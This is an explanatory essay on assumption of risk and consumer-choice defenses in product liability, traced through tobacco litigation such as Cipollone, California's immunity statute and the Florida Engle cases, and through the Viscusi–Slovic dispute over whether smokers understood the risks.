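# Consumer choice and assumption of risk as defenses of hazardous products

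## What does it mean to say that a customer accepted the risk?

A person who has smoked for thirty years develops lung cancer and sues the cigarette maker. The company replies that every pack carried a warning and that the smoker kept buying. This is an informed-choice defense, the claim that a seller is not to blame because customers knew the danger and chose it. Sellers of alcohol, gambling and fast food have made the same claim, and it now comes up in disputes over social media and AI chatbots. People use it in court, as a moral argument, and as a reason to leave a product unregulated. In court it is called assumption of risk, the defense that an injured person knew of a danger and voluntarily accepted it, and so cannot recover damages for all or part of the loss.

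### The maxim and the forms it took

Lawyers trace the defense to a Latin maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, "no wrong is done to one who consents". According to the Supreme Court of Tennessee in *Perez v. McConkey* (1994), Roman lawyers used the maxim to validate a free citizen's sale of himself into slavery. An English court used the idea against an injured servant in 1837, and American judges soon applied it to railway and factory workers. The chief justice of Massachusetts gave three reasons for this in 1842: wages already reflected the chance of injury, workers were as likely as employers to know the dangers, and workers would take more care if they received no compensation for injuries.

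Early judges readily found that a worker had consented to a risk. *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* (Simons, 2002) describes a 1900 Massachusetts case in which an employee complained about a rack and his employer told him to use the racks or leave. He stayed, and a hatchet fell from the rack onto him. The court treated his staying as voluntary and awarded him nothing. Later courts narrowed the defense by no longer counting some pressured choices as voluntary and by requiring that the injured person actually knew of the specific risk the defendant had created.

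The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, set out this narrower version in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* (1965), part of an influential summary of American case law. In one of its illustrations, a man recklessly sets off fireworks in a public place. One bystander fully understands the danger but comes closer to enjoy the show. Another fails to notice the danger, although a careful person would have. A stray rocket hits both. The first bystander recovers nothing, but the second can still sue, because the test is what each actually knew.

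Acceptance can be express or implied. In express assumption of risk, the customer agrees beforehand to release the seller from responsibility, usually through an exculpatory clause. This is a contract term that gives up or limits the right to sue. Courts generally enforce such clauses, though in Tennessee, for example, a clause cannot cover willful or gross negligence or offend public policy. A signed release can cover risks the customer did not know about. Simons notes that a health-club member's waiver may be valid even if she was unaware of the particular hazard that later hurt her.

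In implied assumption of risk, nobody signs anything, and a court infers acceptance from what the person did. The Supreme Court of California distinguished two meanings of the term in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992). Primary assumption of risk means that the defendant had no duty to protect the person from that risk, typically because the risk is part of the activity. A ski resort does not have to flatten moguls, the bumps that make a run difficult, so a skier who falls on one has no claim. Secondary assumption of risk means that the defendant breached a duty and the injured person knowingly faced the resulting danger. A resort must keep its towropes in working order, so a skier who has heard that it neglects them and skis there anyway still has a claim if a rope fails.

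The court described consent to another party's negligence as a legal fiction. Every driver knows that other people drive carelessly, but nobody thinks a driver excuses their carelessness by choosing to drive. Patients who choose surgery know that surgeons make mistakes, but still expect surgeons to be held responsible for malpractice.

Older cases often blur the two ideas. In 1929 New York's highest court rejected the claim of a man who had broken his kneecap on "The Flopper", a moving belt at Coney Island on which riders tried to stay upright. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo remarked, "The timorous may stay at home." According to Simons, the rider may have lost because he accepted a known risk, or because the park was not negligent in offering the ride to people who could see what it did. The distinction made no difference at the time, since he would have recovered nothing on either ground.

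### From all or nothing to percentages

The difference began to matter when states changed their treatment of careless plaintiffs. Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a plaintiff whose carelessness contributed at all to the injury recovered nothing. Most states have replaced it with comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage and reduces the award by the plaintiff's share. The June 2026 update of a law firm's survey, Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), lists only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia as generally keeping the old rule. Ten states use pure comparative fault, under which even a plaintiff who is 99 percent at fault recovers 1 percent of the damages. Ten others give nothing to a plaintiff who is 50 percent or more at fault, and twenty-five give nothing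 to one who is more than 50 percent at fault. South Dakota allows recovery only if the plaintiff's negligence was slight. Some states do not apply their general rule to product cases.

Suppose that the smoker's loss comes to $1,000,000 and that the jury assigns 40 percent of the fault to the smoker and 60 percent to the company. Under comparative fault the award is the loss multiplied by the company's share, so $1,000,000 × 0.60 = $600,000. The old bar would have left the smoker with nothing. A rule that denies recovery at 50 percent or more does not come into play at 40 percent, so the smoker again receives $600,000. The comparative rules diverge only as the customer's share rises:

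| Customer's share of fault | Old bar | Pure comparative fault | No award at 50% or more | No award above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

Supporters of a cut-off argue that past some point people are responsible for their own harm. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, countered in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026) that any strict threshold creates a "knife-edge problem". In the smoker's case, raising his share of the fault from 49.9 to 50.1 percent would reduce an award of $501,000 to nothing.

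Comparative fault also made it hard to justify denying all recovery to a plaintiff who reasonably accepted a known risk, since a merely careless plaintiff could now recover part of the loss. The Supreme Court of Florida illustrated the problem in *Blackburn v. Dorta* (1977) with a tenant who comes home to find a fire in a building that his landlord has negligently let become highly flammable. If the tenant runs in to save his child, he acts reasonably, yet under the strict form of assumption of risk he recovers nothing because he knew the danger and chose to face it. He would be careless to run in for his favorite fedora, but comparative negligence could still allow him partial recovery. The court rejected that result and merged implied assumption of risk into the comparison of fault.

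Most states made the same change, though in different ways. When the Supreme Court of Tennessee surveyed the field in 1994, only five of the 45 other states with comparative fault still treated assumption of risk as a complete bar. ALEC's *Assumption of Risk Act*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, comes with a lower estimate that about half of the states do not recognize the defense, and a call for legislatures to restore it. The two figures need not conflict, because a state can recognize the defense but let it only reduce an award.

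Schwartz observes in *Cigarette Litigation's Offspring* that tobacco companies can plead assumption of risk but are badly placed to plead a smoker's ordinary carelessness, because they would have to argue that buying and using their own product is unreasonable. The California court's version of comparative fault lets them avoid that argument. In *Knight*, the court allowed juries to weigh a plaintiff's voluntary decision to take an unusual risk, whether or not the decision was unreasonable. A jury can therefore reduce a smoker's damages by a percentage for the choice to smoke, even where that choice no longer defeats the claim.

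### Warnings, designs and what everybody knows

Before a jury divides fault by percentage, a customer who sues a product's maker usually has to show that the product was defective. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, a set of extracts from the American Law Institute's texts, gives the standard definitions. In a failure-to-warn claim, the customer argues that the maker did not adequately warn of a foreseeable danger. In a design-defect claim, the customer argues that the design itself made the product unreasonably dangerous. The Institute's later text requires proof that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the harm.

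The customer choice defense relies here on common knowledge. A maker need not warn of a danger that the ordinary public already knows, and is not liable for it. In a 1965 comment, the Institute explained that a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer, with the ordinary knowledge of the community, would expect. "Good tobacco" therefore passed the test even though smoking might be harmful, as did good whiskey and good butter, but tobacco laced with something like marijuana might not.

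The "open and obvious" rule applies similar reasoning to hazards that anyone can see. Ausness, in *Danger Is My Business*, illustrates it with a Michigan case in which people were severely injured diving headfirst into shallow above-ground swimming pools. They argued that the manufacturers should have warned them of paralysis. The court held that no warning was needed because the danger was obvious. Courts defend the rule by reasoning that a needless warning tells users nothing and may distract them from the warnings they need. They once applied the rule to design as well, so that a maker had no duty to remove a hazard that everyone could see, but they have largely abandoned that approach. Obviousness is now one factor among several in judging a design. A printed warning is therefore a much better defense against a claim that the maker failed to warn than against a claim that the maker could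 have made the product safer.

Assumption of risk depends on what the particular person knew, as it did for each bystander in the fireworks case, whereas common knowledge and obviousness depend on what an ordinary consumer knows. A seller can therefore win with these last two defenses without showing that the customer knew of the risk. Ausness points to young children and people with mental disabilities, who may not see a risk that most adults find obvious and who might have heeded a warning.

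### The defense as an argument

Set out in full, the informed-choice defense needs five premises, which together make up the five conditions:

1. Knowledge: the customer knew of the danger and understood how serious it was.
2. Free choice: the customer took it on voluntarily, with a real chance to decline.
3. Capacity: the customer was capable of making a decision of that kind.
4. Scope: the risk that the customer accepted is the one that came about.
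5. Bearing: the person who chose is the person who suffers the harm.

Courts have traditionally looked for actual knowledge of a danger, appreciation of its gravity and voluntary exposure to it, which covers the first two conditions. The requirement that the plaintiff knew of the specific risk covers scope, so the skier accepted moguls but not a rotten towrope. Capacity and bearing get less attention, probably because in the standard case an adult sues over his or her own injury. Product cases do not always fit that pattern. Ausness reports a New York case in which a bus operator declined to buy an optional back-up alarm for its school buses, and a reversing bus then struck one of its drivers. The court found no defect because the operator was knowledgeable and could weigh the risk, even though the operator, rather than the injured driver, had made that decision.

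Each condition can fail outright, or a defeater can undo it, meaning a fact such as deception or compulsion that cancels the normal effect of a person's consent. Even knowing, voluntary exposure is arguably not enough. Simons holds that it should defeat a claim only in two narrow situations. In one, the plaintiff prefers the dangerous option to the safe one that the defendant could have provided, like a passenger who urges the driver to speed. In the other, the plaintiff insists on dealing with a defendant who could have refused, like a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. By the test of preference, a smoker who would have chosen a less dangerous cigarette, had the company been able to offer one, did not accept the risk.

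People who rely on the defense draw four different conclusions from it: that the customer should get no damages, that the seller had no legal duty, that the seller deserves no moral blame, and that the government has no grounds to regulate. Premises that support one of these conclusions may not support another.

The man with the fireworks owes the eager spectator no damages, but he still broke his duty to the people around him and has to pay the bystander who did not see the danger. Similarly, proof that one customer met all five conditions defeats only that customer's claim. A seller that wins because it had no duty, however, has not shown that anyone accepted the risk, since a finding of no duty can stand even when the customer knew nothing about the danger. The Supreme Court of California said explicitly that a complete novice who falls on a mogul has no claim against the resort.

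A court award does not determine moral blame either. A gym that neglects its equipment pays nothing if its waiver is enforceable, but it has still been careless. *Plaintiffs Should Try Sharing in the Blame*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece on a class action by Florida smokers, granted that smokers carry some blame but denied that courts and legislatures should therefore stay out. It argued that even if smokers and companies were equally at fault, doing nothing would not treat them equally, because the companies would escape both punishment and deterrence. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of how much a customer's consent changes the seller's moral position.

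The step to "no ground for regulation" is the hardest to justify. Ausness presents a serious argument for it, based on personal autonomy and consumer choice, that people who tolerate more risk, or would rather spend their money on something else, should be able to buy cheaper and less safe products. But that argument requires the five conditions to hold across the buying public, and a verdict concerns only one plaintiff. The case law does not justify the step either. Courts have not held sellers liable for whole categories of dangerous product, such as alcohol and firearms, and the American Law Institute attributes this to the courts' view that legislatures and agencies are better placed to decide whether such products should be on sale.

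Legislatures have overridden the defense before. For decades, judges held that workers accepted the dangers of their jobs. Every state then passed a workers' compensation law. These laws make employers pay for a range of workplace injuries without proof of fault and bar them from pleading assumption of risk. Nancy Perez, the plaintiff in the Tennessee case, fainted beside a dryer that reached 310 degrees Fahrenheit, after repeated complaints about the heat. She had to argue about assumption of risk only because her employer had fewer than five workers, too few for the state's workers' compensation law to apply.

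## How did cigarette makers use the smoker's choice in court, and did it work?

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for more than forty years the companies paid them no damages. The smoker's choice was only one of the companies' defenses. In one of the first suits, a jury found that Chesterfields were a cause of a man's cancer but that their maker had not been negligent, according to the Third Circuit (1966), a federal appeals court. The case was dismissed in 1967, after two trials and two appeals.

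The companies also wore down the smokers' lawyers. In eight related New Jersey cases, the companies questioned witnesses under oath for 292 days, compared with 107 days for the smokers' side, according to *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993). After smokers dropped nine California suits, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making its opponent spend all his money. Because many suits never reached a jury, the companies' long run of victories is weak evidence that juries accepted the argument from choice.

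### The "good tobacco" comment

The companies' most useful legal text was comment i to Section 402A of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 402A makes the seller of a defective product strictly liable, without proof of carelessness, but the Institute wrote in comment i that "good tobacco" is not unreasonably dangerous.

Glick and Escher (1989), two lawyers for R.J. Reynolds in California, explain in *Personal Choice and Civil Code Section 1714.45* how tobacco got into the comment. In 1961 William Prosser, who led the drafting, told the Institute's members that some products are dangerous even when nothing is wrong with them, such as whiskey and "cigarettes, which cause lung cancer". The drafters had added the word "defective" so that danger alone would not make a seller liable, and in 1962 they named tobacco in the comment. Prosser stated the link to cancer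 as fact three years before the U.S. Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking.

Some judges relied on the comment to end cases before they reached a jury. In 1988 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled against a Tennessee smoker named Roysdon. He had no evidence that his Camels and Winstons carried more risk than people already associated with smoking, so the court held that the cigarettes were not defective. It also upheld the trial judge's decision to accept without proof that the dangers were common knowledge, so R.J. Reynolds did not have to show what Roysdon himself knew.

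The defense's success depended partly on the years at issue. Tennessee law limited Roysdon's evidence to the ten years before he sued in 1984, a period when every pack carried a warning. In the case of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey woman, the Third Circuit later refused to assume that everyone had understood the danger before 1966. Comment i also did not defeat claims that a company had lied or broken a promise, because it concerns only strict liability.

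### Warning labels as a shield

Congress required a caution on every pack from January 1966 and strengthened the wording under a 1969 act. The labels gave the companies evidence that smokers knew of the danger. They also supported a defense of preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress had chosen the wording and barred the states from requiring anything more. The companies argued that a jury awarding damages for a weak warning would in effect be requiring a stronger one, so a smoker could not win damages under state law by attacking the warning.

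The Third Circuit accepted the argument in 1986 for warnings and advertising after 1965, and by Glick and Escher's count more than twenty-five courts had held much the same by 1989. The two lawyers went further and argued that, because federal law treated the labels as adequate, all consumers since 1966 "must therefore be deemed to have assumed such risks". Under their argument, courts would treat smokers as knowing the risks, whatever they actually believed.

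### *Cipollone v. Liggett*

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, smoked Liggett's brands until 1968, and died of lung cancer in 1984. The Third Circuit's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1990) describes what she had heard about the danger. A 1952 advertisement headed "Play Safe" reported that a medical specialist had found no harm to the nose, throat and "accessory organs" of people who smoked Chesterfields. She took the word "mild" in Chesterfield advertising to mean safe. But her husband had told her since 1947 that smoking was bad for her, and showed her news reports linking it to cancer. She prayed to a saint to protect her from the disease, but testified that she did not believe she would get it and that tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you".

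After a four-month trial in 1988, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy. It found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, that this failure contributed to Rose Cipollone's smoking, and that her smoking contributed to her death. It also found that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" exposed herself to a known danger, and assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility and Liggett 20 percent. New Jersey law bars recovery by a plaintiff who is more than 50 percent at fault, so her estate recovered nothing for the failure to warn. The jury awarded her husband, Antonio, $400,000 for his own losses on a separate claim that Liggett's advertising had made an express warranty, a factual promise to buyers, and that Liggett had broken it.

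The Third Circuit overturned both results in 1990. The trial judge had let the jury count Cipollone's smoking after 1965 against her, while preemption kept the jury from judging Liggett's conduct in the same years. The court called this "an unacceptable imbalance" and ordered a new trial, since nobody could tell how much of her 80 percent share of the fault came from smoking after 1965. It set aside the $400,000 award because the judge had prevented Liggett from trying to prove that she disbelieved the advertisements.

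The court agreed with the trial judge that her share of fault could not reduce the warranty award. To win on the warranty claim, her husband had to show that she knew of the advertisements, and he would lose if Liggett proved that she disbelieved them. The court reasoned that she could not have known the danger and still believed the advertisements enough for them to count as a warranty. This reasoning, if accepted, is a problem for any seller that reassures its customers and then argues that they knew the truth.

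The appeals court stood by its earlier ruling on preemption, but it overturned the award because of the faulty instruction about her beliefs. Neither she nor her family received anything. Some accounts of the case get this outcome wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the court had overturned the verdict because of the federal law on warning labels, and vLex's *Tobacco*, a reference entry, calls the case the first in which a former smoker "recovered monetary damages".

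The family appealed on preemption. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the justices held that the 1965 labeling act did not block state damages claims at all. They divided over the 1969 act. Justice John Paul Stevens's lead opinion went through the claims one by one:

| Claim against the company | Does the 1969 act block it? |
|---|---|
| Its advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Yes |
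| Its advertising weakened the effect of the printed warning | Yes |
| It broke a promise made in its advertising | No |
| It lied about a material fact | No |
| It conspired to misrepresent or hide the facts | No |
| Its testing or research was careless | No |

Only four justices joined this part of the reasoning, and three others would have let every claim go ahead. After the ruling, smokers could still argue that deception had invalidated their consent, but it was difficult to argue that the official warning contained too little information.

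Even so, there was no second trial. Antonio Cipollone had died in 1990, and in November 1992 the couple's son agreed to a dismissal that prevented the family from suing again. The family's main law firm estimated that the case cost about $3.5 million in expenses and staff time from the late pre-trial stage onward, almost nine times the award. The industry had also shown that it would appeal every loss. The 80 percent finding is still the best-known example of a jury blaming a smoker, but it has no legal force because the appeals court set it aside.

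### California's immunity and the Carter verdict

California's legislature protected the companies much more than a division of fault would have. Civil Code section 1714.45, part of a 1987 compromise on liability law, shielded makers of "inherently unsafe" consumer products that ordinary consumers know to be unsafe. It took its five examples from comment i: sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco and butter. Smokers could still sue over a manufacturing defect or a broken express warranty.

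The state's association of plaintiffs' lawyers helped draft the statute and defended it, arguing that nobody could remove the dangers without removing the products, and that society had already decided to keep them on sale. A state appeals court confirmed in 1989 that the immunity covered tobacco. The number of smokers' suits pending in California fell from a peak of 35 in December 1986 to 16 by the time of that ruling, and Glick and Escher knew of no new ones since the statute passed.

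California withdrew the immunity for tobacco at the start of 1998. Four years later, its supreme court held that the change did not apply to earlier conduct, so companies remained protected for what they did during the ten years the immunity was in force. The immunity statute was the most complete success of the informed-choice defense in tobacco law, but it did not depend on any smoker's consent, since it protected companies even against smokers who knew nothing of the risks.

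The first payment to an individual smoker came from a Florida case. In 1996 a Jacksonville jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter and his wife. Carter had smoked for more than four decades and developed lung cancer. The defendant was Brown & Williamson, which had taken over the maker of his Lucky Strikes. An appeals court threw out the award, ruling that he had sued too late, but the Supreme Court of Florida restored it in 2000, and the company paid the following year.

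### A product with no safe use

Massachusetts had a narrower version of the defense. A customer who unreasonably used a product they knew to be defective and dangerous could not recover for breach of the seller's implied warranty that the product was fit for ordinary use. Philip Morris raised this defense against the widow of Stephen Haglund, who had died of lung cancer at 51. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held in *Brenda Haglund, executrix, vs. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2006) that a cigarette maker could not normally use it.

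The court relied on the purpose of the defense, which presumes that people can use a product with reasonable safety and penalizes those who use a defective one anyway. Both sides agreed that no cigarette is safe. Because smoking is the ordinary purpose of a cigarette, Haglund had no reasonable use to depart from. The court did not find that he was ignorant of the danger or unable to choose.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked the decision under the headline "No Such Thing As a Reasonable Smoker". It objected that if all smoking is unreasonable, then in effect none of it is. The objection has some force, because the ruling protects a smoker who understood exactly what he was buying, and does so because the product is so dangerous. But Philip Morris sold cigarettes to be smoked, so it had weak grounds for calling smoking them misuse.

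The court left room for the defense in exceptional cases, such as a smoker who ignores a medical condition that makes smoking especially dangerous. United Press International's *Known smoking dangers said no defense* (2006) therefore overstated the ruling by reporting that companies could not use known dangers as a defense. The widow's remaining argument was that Philip Morris could have removed nicotine from its cigarettes. The company's lawyer answered that the process would leave some nicotine and all of the carcinogens, and a jury still found for the company in 2011, as Claims Journal's *Massachusetts Jury Rejects Claim Against Cigarette Maker* (2011) reported.

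### How Florida divides the fault

Florida has produced the largest body of evidence on how juries treat the smoker's choice. In 2006 its supreme court broke up a statewide class action called Engle, partly because comparative fault differed from smoker to smoker. But it let former class members rely on findings from the class trial in their own suits, including that the companies had concealed health risks. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* put the number of possible suits at 9,000. Researchers have collected closing arguments from 159 trials between 2008 and 2016, according to Stanford University's *Robert N. Proctor*, a profile of a historian of the industry. Smokers and their families have won more than half of the trials that ended in a verdict, whereas before 1996 they almost never won.

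Juries that find for the smoker often still assign the smoker part of the blame. In a case brought by the estate of a smoker named Duignan, one jury put 33 percent of the fault on him and a second put 30 percent, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. In another case, reported by FindLaw, the jury held the smoker, Wanette Smith, 45 percent responsible and awarded her widower $600,000 for the loss.

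Whether a smoker's share of the fault reduces the family's compensation depends on the kind of wrong the company committed. After Joan Schoeff's husband died of lung cancer, a jury awarded her $10.5 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer. The trial judge cut the compensation by about a quarter, to $7.87 million, for the husband's share of fault, according to Justia's *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co* (2017). The Florida Supreme Court rejected the cut in *Schoeff v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company*. It held that when a jury finds an intentional wrong, such as fraudulent concealment, compensation is not reduced, even if the jury also finds the smoker partly to blame.

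Five years later the same court made deception harder to prove. The Florida Supreme Court's *Prentice v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* requires proof that the smoker relied on a statement by one of the companies. Some lower courts had let juries infer reliance from the industry's general record of concealment. The vote was 6 to 1, and the dissenting justice called the decision a "fundamental shift" (WGCU News, *Tobacco industry gets a win at Florida Supreme Court*, 2022). He warned that it would make such claims "virtually impossible" to win (Legal Newsline, *Ruling dooms Florida tobacco lawsuits, Supreme Court justice says*). Many of these smokers are dead and cannot say which advertisement or press statement they believed in 1960. R.J. Reynolds used this argument against the estate of a smoker named Rey in a case that reached the Florida District Court of Appeal (2025).

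The two rulings make the smoker's choice useful to the companies' defense again. Smith's widower kept the full $600,000 because the jury had found an intentional wrong. If he had won only on negligence, the 45 percent of fault that the jury assigned to Smith would have reduced the award to $330,000. Families can still bring such claims because the court has also held that federal law does not preempt negligence and strict liability claims in these suits, as Health News Florida's *Justices Deal Blow To Tobacco Industry* reported.

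### The case for the defense

In the 1990s, states sued cigarette makers to recover what they had spent on smokers' care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Robert Levy, a lawyer at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that juries in earlier cases had been right to refuse damages to smokers who knew the risks, and that a state should not escape that defense by suing in its own name. Otherwise a company could sell the same cigarettes to two equally well-informed smokers and be liable only for the one on Medicaid. The states replied that they had never chosen to smoke. That reply addresses whether the party bearing the cost had chosen the risk, but it doesn't answer Levy's point about the smokers themselves.

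Glick and Escher also argued that warnings about smoking had circulated throughout the century, and that the U.S. Supreme Court had noted in 1900 that people were generally aware cigarettes were harmful. They took the fact that more than forty million Americans had quit since 1965 as proof that smokers could act on what they knew. That figure does not settle whether an addicted smoker chooses freely, but it does rule out the claim that no smoker had a choice.

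These arguments are strongest against a claim that selling cigarettes is wrongful in itself, because jurors who award damages on that basis come close to banning a product that legislatures have decided to allow. The arguments are much weaker against a claim that a company lied, because legislatures that allowed companies to sell cigarettes did not also decide to let them mislead people about the product.

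### "Unproven" and "known"

For much of this history, the companies said both that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer and that everybody knew it was dangerous. These positions seem to conflict, but Glick and Escher combined them when they wrote that plaintiffs had smoked "with knowledge of the claimed risks".

American courts let a defendant argue in the alternative. A cigarette company may deny that its cigarettes caused the disease and also argue that, if the jury finds they did, the smoker accepted the risk. The rule is sensible, since otherwise a defendant would have to give up one good defense to use another. Often the two arguments don't conflict. A company can admit that smoking causes lung cancer but dispute that it caused a particular smoker's tumor, or argue that the link was uncertain in 1950 and widely known by 1980.

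But the rule allowing pleading in the alternative covers only what lawyers argue in court. It does not excuse a company for telling the public that the link between smoking and disease is unproven, which may change what customers believe. Rose Cipollone testified that she had often read such statements from cigarette companies and their trade association, the Tobacco Institute. A federal judge in a racketeering case later found that the major companies had deceived the public about the risks for decades. These public statements weaken the companies' claim that the smoker knew the risks.

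The companies can reasonably answer that people can accept a risk nobody has proved. A woman who keeps smoking after hearing that many doctors think it causes cancer has taken a chance with at least some knowledge of the danger. But assumption of risk traditionally requires more. A Norwegian government report on American tobacco suits quotes the test as "knowledge of and appreciation of the precise risk involved". If a company persuades a smoker that a grave danger is only a disputed theory, she accepts a smaller risk than the one she runs. Ignoring the warnings she did hear might justify reducing her damages, but it is a poor reason to deny them altogether.

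According to The Nation, the companies have since stopped arguing that the science is in dispute and now tell juries that everybody knew smoking was dangerous. They no longer contradict themselves at trial, but the change does not help them much with smokers who started in the 1940s and 1950s, because the companies' earlier denials are part of the evidence about what those smokers believed.

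## Did smokers know how dangerous smoking was?

Cigarette companies have survey evidence for their claim that everybody knew smoking was dangerous. In 1985 a research firm telephoned a national sample of Americans aged 16 and over and asked how many "among 100 cigarette smokers" would "get lung cancer because they smoke". The average answer was 43. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies how people respond to risk, analyzed 3,119 of the replies in *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990). He concluded that both smokers and nonsmokers greatly overestimate the danger.

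In his later testimony for the cigarette companies, *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, he put the true figure at 6 to 13 smokers in 100, with a midpoint of about 10. Smokers' answers averaged a few points below nonsmokers' but were still far above that range. People aged 16 to 21 averaged 49, compared with 42 among older respondents.

Viscusi also found that these beliefs affected behavior. People who gave higher estimates of the risk were less likely to smoke, as economists would expect of consumers who weigh a product's dangers against its benefits. He estimated that beliefs about lung cancer discouraged smoking about as much as cigarette taxes did. He also accepted an awkward implication for public health campaigns, that if smokers already overestimate the risk, accurate information would lead more people to smoke.

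### Later surveys, and who paid for them

Viscusi relied on four surveys. The 1985 and 1997 surveys asked how many smokers would get lung cancer, and the other two asked how many would die of it.

| Survey | Lung cancer, per 100 smokers | Death from any smoking-related illness, per 100 smokers | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, national | 43 | Not asked | Law firms preparing for litigation |
| 1991, North Carolina | 38 | 54 | No industry support |
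| 1997, national | 47 | 50 | Tobacco industry |
| 1998, Massachusetts | 48 | 54 | Tobacco industry |
| Viscusi's scientific range | 6–13 | 18–36 | |

He also asked how many years smoking takes off a person's life. In 1991 the average answer was 8.5 years among men and 13.2 among women. He gave the scientific estimate as 3.6 to 7.2 years in his testimony, but as six to eight years in Regulation (2002), a magazine of the Cato Institute. Male smokers in the 1991 survey put the figure at 6.9 years, which falls inside both ranges, so on that measure they did not overestimate the danger.

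Viscusi found the 1985 survey in the files of Jones Day, a law firm that had asked him for advice on hazard warnings. The industry paid him to check the results. He then used the data for his own research, which he described as unpaid and free of conditions. By 2005 he had testified at trial for the cigarette companies about eight times and had received just under $85,000 for his work on the federal racketeering case. His main critics, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Neil Weinstein, testified for the government in the same case, Weinstein in a statement titled *Written Direct*.

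But industry money does not explain the high figures. Slovic himself worked on a later survey, Annenberg II, in which respondents estimated how many of 100 lifelong smokers would die of lung cancer. The average estimate was 48.5 among adults and 60.4 among people aged 14 to 22.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Two questions later, the Annenberg interviewers asked people to divide the same 100 deaths among car accidents, heart disease, stroke, lung cancer and everything else, and the average for lung cancer fell to about 26. Viscusi objected that lung cancer always came fourth on the list, when many respondents had few deaths left to assign, and that people had moved deaths to other diseases that smoking also causes. Both points are fair, and 26 is still twice the top of his range. But an answer that falls by about half when the question changes is probably a rough impression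 of great danger rather than a belief about a number.

Viscusi concluded from his results that further warnings and education would do little. He cited the Hutchinson project, which gave schoolchildren more than 45 hours of teaching about tobacco over several years and made no difference to how many smoked. That result is consistent with his view that the children already knew the risks, but equally consistent with the view that knowing the risks, or learning about them in a classroom, has little influence on whether teenagers smoke.

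### Slovic's objections

In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?*, Slovic (1998) agreed that most young people accept that heavy smoking will probably harm a person's health. But he argued that a figure out of 100 cannot show whether someone knows a risk, because in his view knowing a risk means understanding both the probability of an outcome and its severity. People who are led to judge risks by probability alone rank catching a cold far above AIDS. A teenager might therefore know the odds of lung cancer without realistically understanding what the disease is like. Slovic compared the teenager to a patient deciding whether to have his larynx removed. A doctor can tell the patient that he will almost certainly lose normal speech, but cannot easily convey how that feels.

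Viscusi replied that Slovic himself had acknowledged how hard it would be to think of a disease people dread as much as lung cancer. People can dread a disease without understanding what it is like, but Slovic's standard is demanding. Few people who agree to dangerous surgery or take up motorcycling know what the worst outcome would be like, and courts do not usually treat their consent as invalid for that reason.

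Slovic also doubted that smokers understand how the harm builds up. A pack a day for forty years comes to about 300,000 cigarettes, and each one seems harmless. He surveyed 321 high school students in a small coastal town in Oregon about a person who starts smoking a pack a day at 16. Almost all of them, smokers included, agreed that this would eventually harm the person's health. The 50 students who smoked at least six cigarettes a day were much more likely than nonsmokers to deny the short-term risks:

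- About a third agreed that there is "really no risk at all" for the first few years.
- About 40 percent agreed that the very next cigarette would probably do no harm.
- Half agreed that harmful effects rarely occur until a person has smoked steadily for many years.

A smoker could defend the last two answers, since lung cancer usually takes decades to appear and a single cigarette rarely determines whether someone gets it. The first answer is harder to defend, and Viscusi disputed that it was typical. In Annenberg II, 74 percent of smokers aged 14 to 17 rejected the idea that the first few years carry no risk, and 69 percent thought that the next cigarette would do harm. The two men's figures are closer than their argument suggests, because Viscusi was describing the majority of young smokers and Slovic a large minority. About a third of the regular smokers in Slovic's small sample saw no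 early risk, and about a quarter of the young smokers in Annenberg II, a larger survey, did not reject the idea.

A teenager who plans to stop soon may regard the long-term risks as irrelevant. Here Slovic drew on a University of Michigan study that surveyed high school seniors and followed up five to six years later. Of those who smoked at least a pack a day, 32 percent expected not to be smoking in five years, but only 13 percent had quit by the follow-up, and 72 percent still smoked that much. Of those who had smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 32 percent had quit and 48 percent were smoking more than before. This is good evidence that some young smokers misjudge how hard it is to stop, but about two-thirds of the heaviest smokers did not expect to quit, so the mistake was far from universal.

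In Regulation, Viscusi argued that smokers often say they intend to quit only to deflect criticism. He cited a Philadelphia study in which 41 percent of 11,709 smokers expressed interest in a clinic to help them stop, but only about 150 people used it. In another survey, teenagers predicted that just over one in five smokers who said they would quit would do so. His argument may explain some of the failed forecasts. But a smoker can sincerely want to stop and still not attend a clinic, and the teenagers were being realistic about other smokers rather than themselves.

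Slovic also asked 58 University of Oregon students who smoked daily whether they would still start smoking if they could go back. About 55 percent said no and 36 percent said yes. When Slovic later relied on a similar question in court, Viscusi objected that people cannot reliably reconstruct what they knew years earlier, and that a long series of questions about the dangers of smoking prompts them to express regret. His objection is sound with respect to knowledge, because people can regret a well-informed choice.

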